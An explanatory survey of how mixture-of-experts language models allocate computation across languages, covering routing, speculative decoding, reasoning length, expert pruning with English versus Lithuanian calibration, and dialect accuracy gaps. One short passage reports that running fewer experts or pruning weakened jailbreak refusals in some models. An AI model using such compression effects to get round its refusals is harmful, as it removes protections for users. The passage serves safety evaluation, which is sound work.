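Dag and colleagues found a similar pattern when they expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 to 200 languages. Restoring the average loss on the original 50 languages took 1.92 times the original model's computation. The expanded model then performed at least as well as before on only 18 of those 50, and the 32 on which it performed worse included both high- and low-resource languages. Restoring the loss on every one of the 50 took about 2.32 times the original computation. Both the original model and the expanded one were sparse, so the result does not show whether a dense model would have spread the losses more evenly.

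### Equal arithmetic or equal memory

The 83% reduction comes from comparing models with equal active parameters, but the largest model with 32 experts stores 16 times as many parameters as its dense counterpart. Additional languages might harm a dense model with that many parameters just as little. It would need far more arithmetic per token, so which comparison is fair depends on whether computation or memory is scarce. Even with equal arithmetic, the models with 32 experts typically took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours to train as the dense ones, partly because the team had not optimised the software for speed.

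Whether a sparse model outperforms a dense one can depend on whether they are matched on active or stored parameters. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) compared models with fewer than 25 million parameters. The sparse model's loss was 0.076 lower than that of a dense model with equal active parameters, but 0.018 higher than that of a dense model with equal stored parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) found that, at 2 and 7 billion parameters, a well-chosen sparse design can outperform a dense one even with equal stored parameters, computation and data. Both results are for overall performance, not performance in individual languages.

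Dag and colleagues compared two sparse models that each store about 380 million parameters. One has 93 million active parameters and 16 experts per layer, and the other has 190 million active parameters and 4 experts per layer. With equal computation, the 4-expert model had a loss 0.011 lower after training on 12 languages. After training on 200 languages, the 16-expert model had a loss 0.018 lower on the same 12. More experts can therefore be more useful when a model covers many languages, even without extra memory. But the 16-expert model also processes about twice as much text for the same computation, which may explain part of its advantage when each language gets only a small share of the text.

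Other comparisons by language are less informative. *Group then Scale* (2025) reports that a model with experts for groups of similar languages beat a dense model that had also received further training, but the sparse model had more parameters and took more compute to train.

Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, compared dense and sparse models of Greek and English with about 121 million active parameters. Using 16 experts lowered the loss relative to the dense model by 0.079 in Greek and 0.112 in English, although Greek made up 74% of the training text. The Greek test included many synthetic mathematics problems, which the training text lacked, and extra experts helped least on those. Going from 16 to 32 experts lowered the loss by 0.031 in English and by 0.027 to 0.032 on the other kinds of Greek text, so the two languages benefited about equally when the mathematics problems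 were excluded.

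## Computation that varies from token to token

Some MoE models run more experts on some tokens than on others, and some inference methods skip layers or have a smaller model draft the text. A language can therefore get more or less computation per token than English. Studies of variable routing mostly compare common tokens with rare ones, or easy tokens with hard ones, so they give little direct evidence about languages. The best-measured case is speculative decoding, the method that uses a smaller model's drafts. It speeds up text generation much less in many low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but does not change the quality of the text.

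### Capacity limits

Before software that drops no tokens became common, many MoE models limited how many tokens an expert could process from each batch, and surplus tokens skipped that expert. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) set the limit 10% above the expected load.

A limit on how many tokens each expert can process puts a language at a disadvantage if its tokens are concentrated in a few experts. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 tokens in a single language, and each token should use 8 of 128 experts. The average load is 62.5 tokens per expert, so a limit 10% above that gives each expert 68 places. If the tokens spread evenly over 45 experts, they can fill 45 × 68 = 3,060 places, or about 3.1 experts per token. If they spread evenly over 32, they get only about 2.2 experts per token. The gap between 45 and 32 experts is about the largest between English and Hebrew in most of Qwen3's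 layers, though Qwen3 does not necessarily have such a limit.

In a mixed batch, the same Hebrew text might lose no computation, because each expert's token limit rises with the size of the batch and the other text may use other experts. The amount of computation a message gets would then depend partly on other people's messages in the batch.

### Zero-computation experts

MoE++ adds experts that do almost no arithmetic. A zero expert outputs nothing, a copy expert returns its input, and a constant expert mixes the input with a learned vector. The router still selects two experts per token, so a token can use two, one or none of the ordinary experts.

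LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the same idea on a larger scale. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the router selects 12 experts per token. On average, eight of these are ordinary experts, with a standard deviation of about three across tokens, and the rest return their input unchanged. The number of active parameters ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion, so each ordinary expert adds about 1.06 billion.

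One language could use at most 1.7 times as many active parameters per token as another. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion active parameters per token, which puts its limit at about 1.6 times. Tokenization premiums can be much larger.

LongCat-Flash keeps the average at eight by adjusting a small bias on each ordinary expert's score. This controls the average over the whole training batch but not the average for each language. If a language makes up a share $s$ of the tokens, the constraint is

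$$s \, k_{\text{rare}} + (1 - s) \, k_{\text{other}} = 8$$

where $k_{\text{rare}}$ and $k_{\text{other}}$ are the average numbers of ordinary experts per token. For a language with 1% of the tokens, $k_{\text{rare}}$ could be 12 or 4, and $k_{\text{other}}$ would change only to 7.96 or 8.04. A further term in the training objective pushes smaller batches toward the same ratio, which may limit such differences if a small batch is all in one language.

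Results from MoE++ suggest that languages whose text is split into many pieces could get less computation per token. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues counted how many ordinary experts each token used, across more than 60,000 tokens. The verb "touch" used 1.77 on average, most nouns used 1.5 to 1.7, and word fragments such as "pper" and "ather" usually used fewer than 1.5. But the training text was mostly English, where the start of a word often makes the rest easy to guess. In a language that the tokenizer splits into single letters, the fragments carry most of the meaning, and a router trained on more of that language might treat them differently.

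### Rare tokens and rare languages

Other designs give rare tokens more experts. *ReMoE* (2024) runs an expert whenever its score is above zero, so the number of experts can vary from token to token. In a small model, rare tokens such as "©" and "OTAL" used more experts than common ones such as "the". *ProbMoE* (2026) used a different routing method and found, over 656,000 tokens, that the number of experts fell gradually as tokens became more common.

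In *LD-MoLE*, Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models by adding small experts to them. They measured only the 200 most common tokens, so their results provide little evidence about rare ones. They also point out that ReMoE's rule can leave a token with no expert, while theirs always selects at least one.

A rare language can consist of common tokens. If a tokenizer has whole words for the language, those words will be rare in the training text and may get extra experts. If it splits the language into bytes or letters that other languages also use, the tokens may be common and get fewer experts. Total computation can still be higher in the second case because there are more tokens. For example, a sentence split into 50 tokens that average 1.4 experts each needs 70 expert runs per layer, while one split into 25 tokens that average 1.8 needs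 45.

### Expert-choice and threshold routing

Expert-choice routing selects tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. Each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, the ones in the batch with the highest scores for that expert. All experts then have equal loads, but a token may get many experts or none. The method is awkward for generating text because a token's rank depends on later tokens that do not exist yet. Li cites this as one reason it has not replaced fixed top-k routing. Expert-choice results can also depend on other users' messages in the same batch.

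Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, replace the ranking with a cutoff for each expert. An expert runs on every token whose score exceeds its cutoff, so other tokens no longer matter. After each training batch, the cutoff moves slightly toward the score that would have admitted one token in 16:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.999 \, c_i + 0.001 \, r_i^*$$

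Here $c_i$ is the cutoff of expert $i$, and $r_i^*$ is the score that exactly one sixteenth of the tokens in the batch reach. The models have 16 routed experts and one always-on expert, so a token uses one routed expert on average. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this routing method lowered the loss by 0.067 compared with fixed top-k routing.

Equal loads across experts do not guarantee a rare language any particular share of computation. Suppose 5% of the tokens are Hebrew and the rest are English. Each expert admits 6.25% of all tokens, so every expert could admit all the Hebrew ones. Hebrew tokens would then use 16 routed experts each, and English tokens would use an average of 0.21. If no Hebrew token passed any cutoff, Hebrew tokens would use only the always-on expert, and English tokens would average 1.05 routed experts.

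Sun and colleagues measured how the number of experts a token receives varies with its difficulty, using loss as the measure of difficulty. With expert-choice routing over batches of 2,000 tokens, harder tokens got more experts. With threshold routing, the relationship was flatter, and the number of experts peaked for tokens of medium difficulty and fell for the hardest ones. Expert-choice routing also gave a much flatter curve over batches of 8,000 tokens than over batches of 2,000. Sun and colleagues describe the relationship as dependent on the setup.

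If text in a rare language behaves like hard English text, expert choice with small batches would give it extra computation, but threshold routing would not. A token unlike anything the experts have learned might score low for all of them. This is speculative, because the models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of English educational web pages, and the study does not break its counts down by language. There appears to be no published breakdown by language for either routing method.

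### Early exit

Early exit saves computation by skipping the remaining layers once the model seems sure of the next token. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), the model calculates a confidence score after each layer and stops at the first layer where

$$c^i \ge \lambda^i$$

where $c^i$ is the confidence at layer $i$ and $\lambda^i$ is the threshold for that layer. A token that leaves a 48-layer model after layer 24 uses about half the usual computation.

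A model that is less confident in a rare language would use more layers for it. But if developers use English text to set the confidence threshold for stopping, and the model is overconfident in Swahili, it will stop too early and make more mistakes. Splitting letters into bytes can also make the model stop early, because the last byte of a letter is often easy to predict from the ones before it.

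The right threshold varies with the text. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) reports that a relatively low threshold maintained performance on questions about English passages and on news summaries, while the translation dataset IWSLT needed a higher one. These results differ in both task and language, so they don't isolate the effect of language. Measurements of early exit by language appear to be missing from the literature.

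Stopping too early could be especially harmful in low-resource languages. The masking experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that Qwen3 relies heavily on certain experts in its last layers to process Swahili, and early exit would skip those layers.

### How speculative decoding works

A large model normally needs one full pass for each token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the small model gives a drafted token probability $q$ and the large model gives it probability $p$, the system always accepts the token when $p \ge q$ and accepts it with probability $p/q$ otherwise. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens with $p > q$, with probability proportional to $p - q$.

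Under this rule, the text has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so only the speed can differ between languages. Suppose the small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The small model drafts "yes" 80% of the time, and the system accepts 0.5/0.8 of those drafts, so it outputs "yes" 50% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, it replaces "yes" with "no". Together with the 20% of drafts that were already "no", this brings "no" to 50% as well.

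The speed depends on the acceptance rate $\alpha$, the probability that a drafted token passes the check, which is 0.7 in this example. If the small model drafts $\gamma$ tokens at a time and one of its passes takes a fraction $c$ of the time of a large-model pass, the expected speed-up is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma + 1}}{(1 - \alpha)(\gamma c + 1)}$$

With $\gamma = 4$, $c = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the system produces an average of (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2 = 3.36 tokens per round. Each round takes as long as 1.4 passes of the large model, so the speed-up is 2.4 times. The table gives results for lower acceptance rates.

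| Acceptance rate | Tokens produced per round | Speed-up | Tokens the large model processes per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.36 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 2.62 | 1.87 | 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 3.5 |

The last column counts five positions per round. When a language has a low acceptance rate, the system discards most of the drafts, so each token of text takes more computation. Speakers of that language still wait longer.

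### Unequal speed-ups

Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, measured acceptance rates on a version of the MGSM mathematics problems, using a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to draft for one with 3 billion. The average acceptance rate differed by 13 percentage points between the fastest and slowest languages. In the example above, a drop of that size reduces the speed-up from 2.40 to 1.87. Japanese had the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest accuracy.

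The study attributes the gap mainly to how well the small model knows each language. Let $r_q$ be the average distance between the small model's predictions and the true probabilities of the next token, and $r_p$ the same distance for the large model, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the large model is at least as accurate as the small one,

$$|\alpha - (1 - r_q)| \le r_p$$

For example, if $r_p$ is 0.05 and $r_q$ is 0.30, the acceptance rate must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. The limit is less informative for a language that both models predict badly, because they may agree by making the same mistakes. On individual MGSM problems, the small model's accuracy in this sense had a moderate rank correlation of 0.44 with the acceptance rate.

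Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, compared nine low-resource languages, from Tamazight to Nepali, with Hindi, Spanish, German and Chinese. The models translated sentences from English and wrote short stories. When a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters drafted for one with 9 billion, the speed-up in most of the low-resource languages was barely above 1×. The high-resource languages gained substantially in translation, but the pattern was less clear for stories.

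With a pair of Llama 3.2 models, more drafts passed the check, but the speed-up was around or below 1 in all languages. The small model was a third the size of the large one, so drafting took too long. Drafting with larger Qwen models also raised acceptance but did not consistently raise speed. Paudel and colleagues calculated the speed-ups from acceptance rates and measured pass times, so the speed of a complete system could differ somewhat. They report moderate evidence that low-resource languages gain less.

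A small speed-up adds to the delay from a high tokenization premium. If a message takes twice as many tokens in one language as in another, and the speed-ups are 1.02 for the first language and 2.40 for the second, readers of the first wait 4.7 times as long as readers of the second. With equal speed-ups, they would wait twice as long.

Both teams tried to improve the small model, since changing it does not affect the large model's text. Sandler and colleagues trained it further, with extra weight on the languages where it differed most from the large model. This improved their measure of equality between languages by 12% on average. Paudel and colleagues trained the small model to imitate the large one and found that the gains transferred poorly to other tasks in the same language. They also tried replacing the small model with simple statistics of which tokens tend to follow which. The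 resulting drafts passed the check much less often, but took so little time to produce that they still gave moderate speed-ups.

The models in both studies are dense, so speed-ups can be unequal without a router. An MoE model could add a further difference between languages. The formula assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than producing one, but five tokens in Qwen3 can use up to 40 experts per layer instead of 8, and loading the extra parameters takes time. A language whose tokens share experts would need fewer and might lose less speed.

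### Length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their computation also depends on how long they reason. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, 25 school exam questions in 43 languages. Each model answered every question five times at each effort level. The table shows the average accuracy in percent and the output tokens per answer, calculated from the study's totals.

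| Effort | GPT-5.1 accuracy | GPT-5.1 tokens | Opus 4.5 accuracy | Opus 4.5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 11 | – | – |
| Low | 93.7 | 108 | 94.6 | 96 |
| Medium | 94.7 | 267 | 96.2 | 148 |
| High | 95.7 | 690 | 96.6 | 420 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.1 in every language. The gain from no effort to high effort ranged from 6.4 points in Bulgarian to 25.6 in Hebrew. Most of the gain came with the first hundred or so tokens, and going from medium to high effort added one point but used 2.6 times as many tokens. Each question is worth four points, so the results are too coarse to rank languages reliably by how much they gain. The languages are also mostly well resourced.

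Longer reasoning did not generally coincide with better results across languages. In both models, the languages that cost more to run tended to have lower accuracy (correlations of −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT-5.1). The cost includes the tokens in both the question and the reasoning. For Claude, the numbers of question and reasoning tokens had a correlation of 0.95 across languages, which suggests that the tokenizer causes much of the difference. For GPT-5.1 the correlation was only 0.33, so the length of its reasoning varied for other reasons too.

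Other studies find smaller or opposite differences in length. *PluraMath* (2026) reports similar lengths for high-resource and underrepresented languages. On easier mathematics problems, models often wrote slightly more in the underrepresented languages, but on harder ones they sometimes wrote less, probably because they failed to reach a solution. The best models wrote about the same amount in both groups. *EfficientXLang* (2025) found that reasoning in languages other than English often took fewer tokens. Accuracy hardly changed on easier problems, but on harder ones it was lower in Hindi than in Chinese and Russian.

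If a model reasons in the user's language, the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of reasoning. With a premium of 4.43, 1,000 tokens of Hindi hold about as much content as 226 tokens of English. The model can also reason in a different language from the question. Sapenov and Savelka saw Claude answer Kazakh questions partly in Russian.

Reasoning in English can help a model more than reasoning at greater length in the original language. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) compared the two approaches in nine languages and found that larger models improved when they reasoned in English, while reasoning in the language of the question lagged behind. In *PluraMath*, instructing models to reason in English raised accuracy in some languages for several models, including the MoE models Nemotron-3-Nano and gpt-oss-120b.

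## What happens when experts are removed to save memory

Developers can shrink a trained MoE model by deleting some of its experts. If they use only English text to choose which experts to delete, the smaller model can keep almost all its skill in English but lose much of its skill in another language. The clearest evidence is from Lithuanian, where adding Lithuanian text to the text used to choose experts prevents most of the loss and only slightly reduces the model's skill in English.

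### Why developers delete experts

An MoE model must hold all its experts in memory. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports that an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B is 61.1 gigabytes. Removing a quarter of the experts from every layer reduces this to 46.6 gigabytes, and removing half reduces it to 32.1.

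Removing experts, called expert pruning, saves memory but not arithmetic, because the router still picks eight experts for each token. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) describes what can happen to a token in a pruned layer. If all the experts the router would have picked are still there, the layer processes the token as before. More often, some are missing and the router picks others instead. In the worst case, it replaces all of them. Developers often do no further training after pruning, so the substitutes are not trained to do what the missing experts did.

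### How REAP scores experts

To decide which experts to delete, developers run a sample of text, called the calibration text, through the model and score each expert on it. The simplest rule deletes the experts that run least often, but it can fail badly. When Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) used it in *REAP the Experts* to remove half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, the average coding score fell from 63.6% to 1.0%. With their own rule, Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning (REAP), the score was 61.9%.

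REAP estimates how much a layer's output would change without the expert. If pruning removes expert $j$, which has weight $w_j(x)$ and output $E_j(x)$ on token $x$, and expert $i$ takes its place, the swap changes the layer's output by at most

$$w_j(x) \left( \lVert E_j(x) \rVert + \lVert E_i(x) \rVert \right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. The substitute differs from token to token, so REAP uses only the part that depends on the removed expert. It averages that part over $X_j$, the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $j$:

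$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} w_j(x) \, \lVert E_j(x) \rVert$$

REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. Because the score is an average over the tokens an expert receives, a specialist that runs rarely can still score high. An expert that receives no calibration tokens scores 0 and is among the first deleted.

An expert used mainly for one language can therefore score low when the calibration text doesn't include that language. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token, and every expert's output has a length of 10. The table shows the routing of 100 English and 100 Lithuanian tokens, and the expert scores from each kind of calibration text.

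| Expert | English tokens received | Average weight on them | Lithuanian tokens received | Average weight on them | Score, English text | Score, Lithuanian text | Score, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 90 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

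Expert 4 accounts for 45% of the Lithuanian selections and 5% of the English ones. It scores lowest when the calibration text is English, so a developer who removes a quarter of the experts deletes it. When the text is Lithuanian or mixed, the developer instead deletes expert 3, which accounts for 10% of the Lithuanian selections and 20% of the English ones.

Expert 4 would still be removed if 1% of the calibration tokens were Lithuanian. Its score would rise only to 1.4, because most of the tokens it received would still be English, with low weights. But if the router sent it no English tokens, a single typical Lithuanian token would raise its score from 0 to 6.

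The subject of the calibration text has a similar effect. When Lasby and colleagues used general English web text instead of code, several of the compressed models could no longer write coherent programs. *OMP-MoE* (2026), which uses a different pruning rule, removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts without lowering its mathematics score after calibration on mathematics or its coding score after calibration on code. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues pruned four models using biomedical calibration text and found that general ability fell.

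### English and Lithuanian calibration compared

Rasymas and Kvedaras used REAP to prune four MoE models with 26 to 35 billion parameters: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Google's Gemma 4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash. They removed 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer. The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or half of each, and came from either Wikipedia or Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that exists in both languages. These combinations gave 48 pruned models.

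Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent large web crawl, against 42.6% for English. The full models still handled it fairly well, scoring between 73.8% and 91.1% on Belebele's reading questions. With English calibration and 25% of the experts removed, the median loss on Belebele was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. The worst case was Qwen3-30B-A3B calibrated on English Europarl text. Its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, no better than guessing, while its English accuracy fell one point to 93.3%.

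The next table gives averages over the four models and both sources of text. The reading gap is the number of points lost in Lithuanian minus the number lost in English. The last two columns show how much worse the models became at predicting Wikipedia text.

| Calibration text | Experts removed | Reading gap, in points | Rise in English loss | Rise in Lithuanian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25% | 23.5 | 5.2% | 55.2% |
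| Lithuanian | 25% | 3.0 | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| English | 50% | 30.6 | 17.6% | 134.3% |
| Lithuanian | 50% | 5.1 | 22.1% | 14.0% |

Lithuanian calibration removed most of the damage that pruning did to Lithuanian. Compared with English calibration, it raised Lithuanian reading accuracy by an average of 25.5 points across the two pruning levels. It never significantly lowered English reading accuracy, which was 2.5 points higher on average. The median English gain was only 0.8 points, so much of that average comes from a few bad results with English calibration, such as Gemma 4's 19.7-point loss in English when calibrated on English Wikipedia. In English text prediction, however, loss rose slightly more with Lithuanian calibration at 25% pruning and clearly more at 50%. Rasymas and Kvedaras did not test open-ended writing in English.

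The text split evenly between Lithuanian and English worked almost as well as Lithuanian text alone. Lithuanian reading accuracy was 3.0 points lower, and English text prediction was slightly better. A developer therefore doesn't need to choose between languages when there are only two. This result doesn't show how well a sample would work if it were divided among 20 or 50 languages.

Two further results suggest that language itself caused the difference. Lithuanian calibration produced a larger gain with Europarl (29.7 points) than with Wikipedia (21.3), even though the Europarl samples in different languages came from the same proceedings. It also improved translation from Lithuanian into English by 18 chrF++ points. That task requires the model to read Lithuanian but not write it, so removing experts had damaged reading as well as writing.

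Pruning also badly damaged the models' writing. When English-calibrated models were pruned by 25%, about a third of the words in their completed Lithuanian translations looked Lithuanian but appeared in neither the reference translations nor the full models' output. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, wrote "aiščiai" instead of "aiškiai" (clearly). With Lithuanian calibration, the share of such words was 6.2%, which probably reflects normal variation in wording. Some models produced only part of the byte sequence for an accented letter, which then appeared as an invalid character. At 50% pruning, 59.4% of the English-calibrated models' translations into Lithuanian contained more English than Lithuanian words. Qwen3 had also switched languages in the masking experiments.

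Pruning half the experts was risky with any calibration text. Even with Lithuanian text, three of the four models lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian reading. Gemma 4 scored no better than chance in Lithuanian with all six calibration samples and answered "A" to many of the questions. The gap between its English and Lithuanian scores was sometimes close to zero, but only because its English had collapsed as well. The best result came from Qwen3.6 at 25% pruning, which stayed within one point of the full model's reading accuracy in both languages when calibrated with Lithuanian or mixed Europarl text.

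### Which experts Lithuanian loses

At 25% pruning, 90–94% of the experts kept were the same under English and Lithuanian calibration, so the difference in accuracy depends on fairly few experts. Rasymas and Kvedaras measured how often the full models had used the removed experts on Wikipedia text in each language. The experts removed after English calibration had accounted for 20.2% of the Lithuanian selections and 13.6% of the English ones. Those removed after Lithuanian calibration had accounted for 12.2% of the Lithuanian selections and 15.3% of the English ones.

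In a model that runs eight experts per token, a 20.2% loss means replacing about 1.6 of the eight in each layer, while a 13.6% loss means replacing about 1.1. The average difference of half an expert per layer seems small compared with the damage, so which experts are removed probably matters more than how many.

Deleting a few experts could do a lot of harm in the last layers, where the eight most used experts received 55–72% of the Lithuanian selections, depending on the model, and 19–39% of the English ones. English selections are spread over more experts, so a few deletions leave more of them available. The concentration in Lithuanian resembles the drop in usage entropy that Bar Joseph and colleagues found for Hebrew. Pruning calibrated on English removed an average of 0.9 to 2.9 of Lithuanian's eight most used experts per layer, while pruning calibrated on Lithuanian removed at most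 0.7.

The link between these deletions and the loss of accuracy is correlational. Across the 24 models with 25% of experts removed, those that lost more Lithuanian routing also lost more Lithuanian accuracy (rank correlation 0.72). The correlation was 0.87 for the first layers alone, so damage to how the model processes Lithuanian input may matter as much as damage to how it generates Lithuanian output. But these figures combine models with different calibration languages. Among the English-calibrated models, those that lost much more Lithuanian than English routing did not have larger accuracy gaps. Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed although its extra loss of Lithuanian routing was small and spread evenly across layers.

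As a next step, Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest restoring the deleted experts one group at a time, which would test the explanation directly. They pruned each model only once per setting, so another sample of the same kind of text could give somewhat different results. The calibration samples also included a short chat prompt before each text. Up to 48% of the experts on which English and Lithuanian calibration disagreed ran so rarely that the prompt alone could account for all their use.

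Compression can hurt some languages more than English even in models without a router. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which removing half the weights lowered accuracy in written answers by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The study pruned individual weights rather than whole experts, and Rasymas and Kvedaras list the result among those for dense models. In an MoE model, narrow routing may also make a language more fragile.

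### Studies in which English calibration transfers well

English calibration seems to work much better for languages with plenty of training text. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b and tested it on multiple-choice questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. With moderate pruning, calibrating on English text worked about as well as calibrating on text in the test language. When they removed more experts, accuracy fell faster with English calibration text.

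This test may miss moderate damage. On MMLU, the pruned models in the same study scored between 58.5% and 61.7%, higher than the full model's 56.3%. Pruning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the scores probably depend partly on how the models respond to the test format.

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, also found good transfer across languages. They calibrated gpt-oss-20b on translation from English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, then removed half the experts. The average translation score for German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Russian, Spanish and Mandarin were absent from the calibration text. This does not show that English text alone is enough for calibration, because the calibration text included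 the model's own translations into four other languages.

Heavier pruning affected the languages in that study unequally. After Martin and colleagues removed 75% of the experts and briefly trained the model to recover its translation skill, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic recovered less well than the languages with more text. Pruning also harmed translation out of English more than translation into English, as in the Lithuanian study.

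A second study from Hostinger found little difference between languages on most practical tasks. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning by either deleting experts with REAP or merging them. They tested the models on five of Hostinger's own tasks, such as sorting products into categories and writing marketing emails, in 17 to 35 languages per task. Nine of 40 comparisons showed significantly more damage in other languages than in English. Eight of the nine came from one task, writing short descriptions of domain names.

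Part of that exception comes from the task. The prompt asks for a text in the user's language that opens with a translation of "This domain is", and the compressed Qwen3 models often copied the English words instead, which is not an error when the answer is in English. When REAP removed 25% of Qwen3's experts, the share of acceptable descriptions in other languages fell from 92.6% to 76.6%, while the English share rose from 98.2% to 99.4%. The copied phrase explains only 37% of the loss in the other languages, so the model had also deteriorated in some other way.

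The mix of languages in the calibration text may explain why this study found much less damage than the Lithuanian one. The text came from real customer conversations and was at least 68% English, but the rest included many of the tested languages. In the Lithuanian study, calibration text split evenly between two languages also prevented most of the damage. Another possible explanation is that many of the production tasks ask for short answers in a fixed form, which could hide a weaker command of the language.

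Resource level is a plausible explanation for Salim and colleagues' results. The non-English languages they studied all have plenty of training text. Chen and colleagues found that most of these languages have few exclusive experts in Qwen3, so English text is likely to activate many of the experts they need. Lithuanian depends on a narrower set of experts, some of which English hardly uses.

The models and pruning rules differ too. The gpt-oss-20b model that Salim and colleagues pruned has 32 experts per layer, while the models in the Lithuanian study have 64 to 256, so each expert in gpt-oss-20b may serve more languages. Salim and colleagues searched for the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's original output. Martin and colleagues ranked experts by the total weight each received and kept more of them in the layers where languages differ most. At 50% pruning, their method preserved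 translation better than REAP in both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The type of test explains less of the difference, because Lithuanian accuracy collapsed on both multiple-choice questions and translation. A more direct comparison would be to prune one model with REAP, using only English text, and then test it in both German and Lithuanian.

### Refusals after pruning

Saving computation or memory can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) found that running fewer experts per token, without deleting any, significantly weakened refusals under one jailbreak in three of nine MoE models, although general accuracy fell by less than two points. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* reports that the safety effects of deleting and merging experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5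 depend heavily on the safety data used.

The Lithuanian study did not test refusals, so it cannot show whether pruning affects them more in Lithuanian than in English. Its results suggest that checking a pruned model's refusals only in English would be unsafe. Of the eight models calibrated on English and pruned by 25%, five stayed within two points of their original English reading accuracy but lost 19 to 68 points in Lithuanian. A model that no longer understands a harmful request in Lithuanian might fail to refuse it, but it might also be unable to give a useful answer, so a test would have to measure both whether the model refuses and whether its answers are useful.

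## Dialects, non-native speakers and topics

Different dialects of English need almost the same number of tokens, but models solve problems in African American English less accurately than the same problems in standard American English. Adding a description of the user to a question can also change the answer. Token counts therefore explain little of the difference between groups who share a language. The same gaps appear in dense models, so they can arise without a router.

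### Dialects of English

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) counted the tokens in African American English tweets and in standard American rewrites of them. The original tweets averaged seven more tokens per 100 words across seven tokenizers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's. In a second collection, Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens than standard English, but Indian and Singaporean English took fewer.

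Yang also tested eight models on 1,200 reasoning problems in both African American and standard English. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen, 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen, 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | −1.5 |
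| Gemma, 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma, 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama, 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama, 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 |

All eight models also did worse on African American English when they answered without written reasoning. GPT-5.5's score dropped by 3.1 points, which means it gave about a third more wrong answers.

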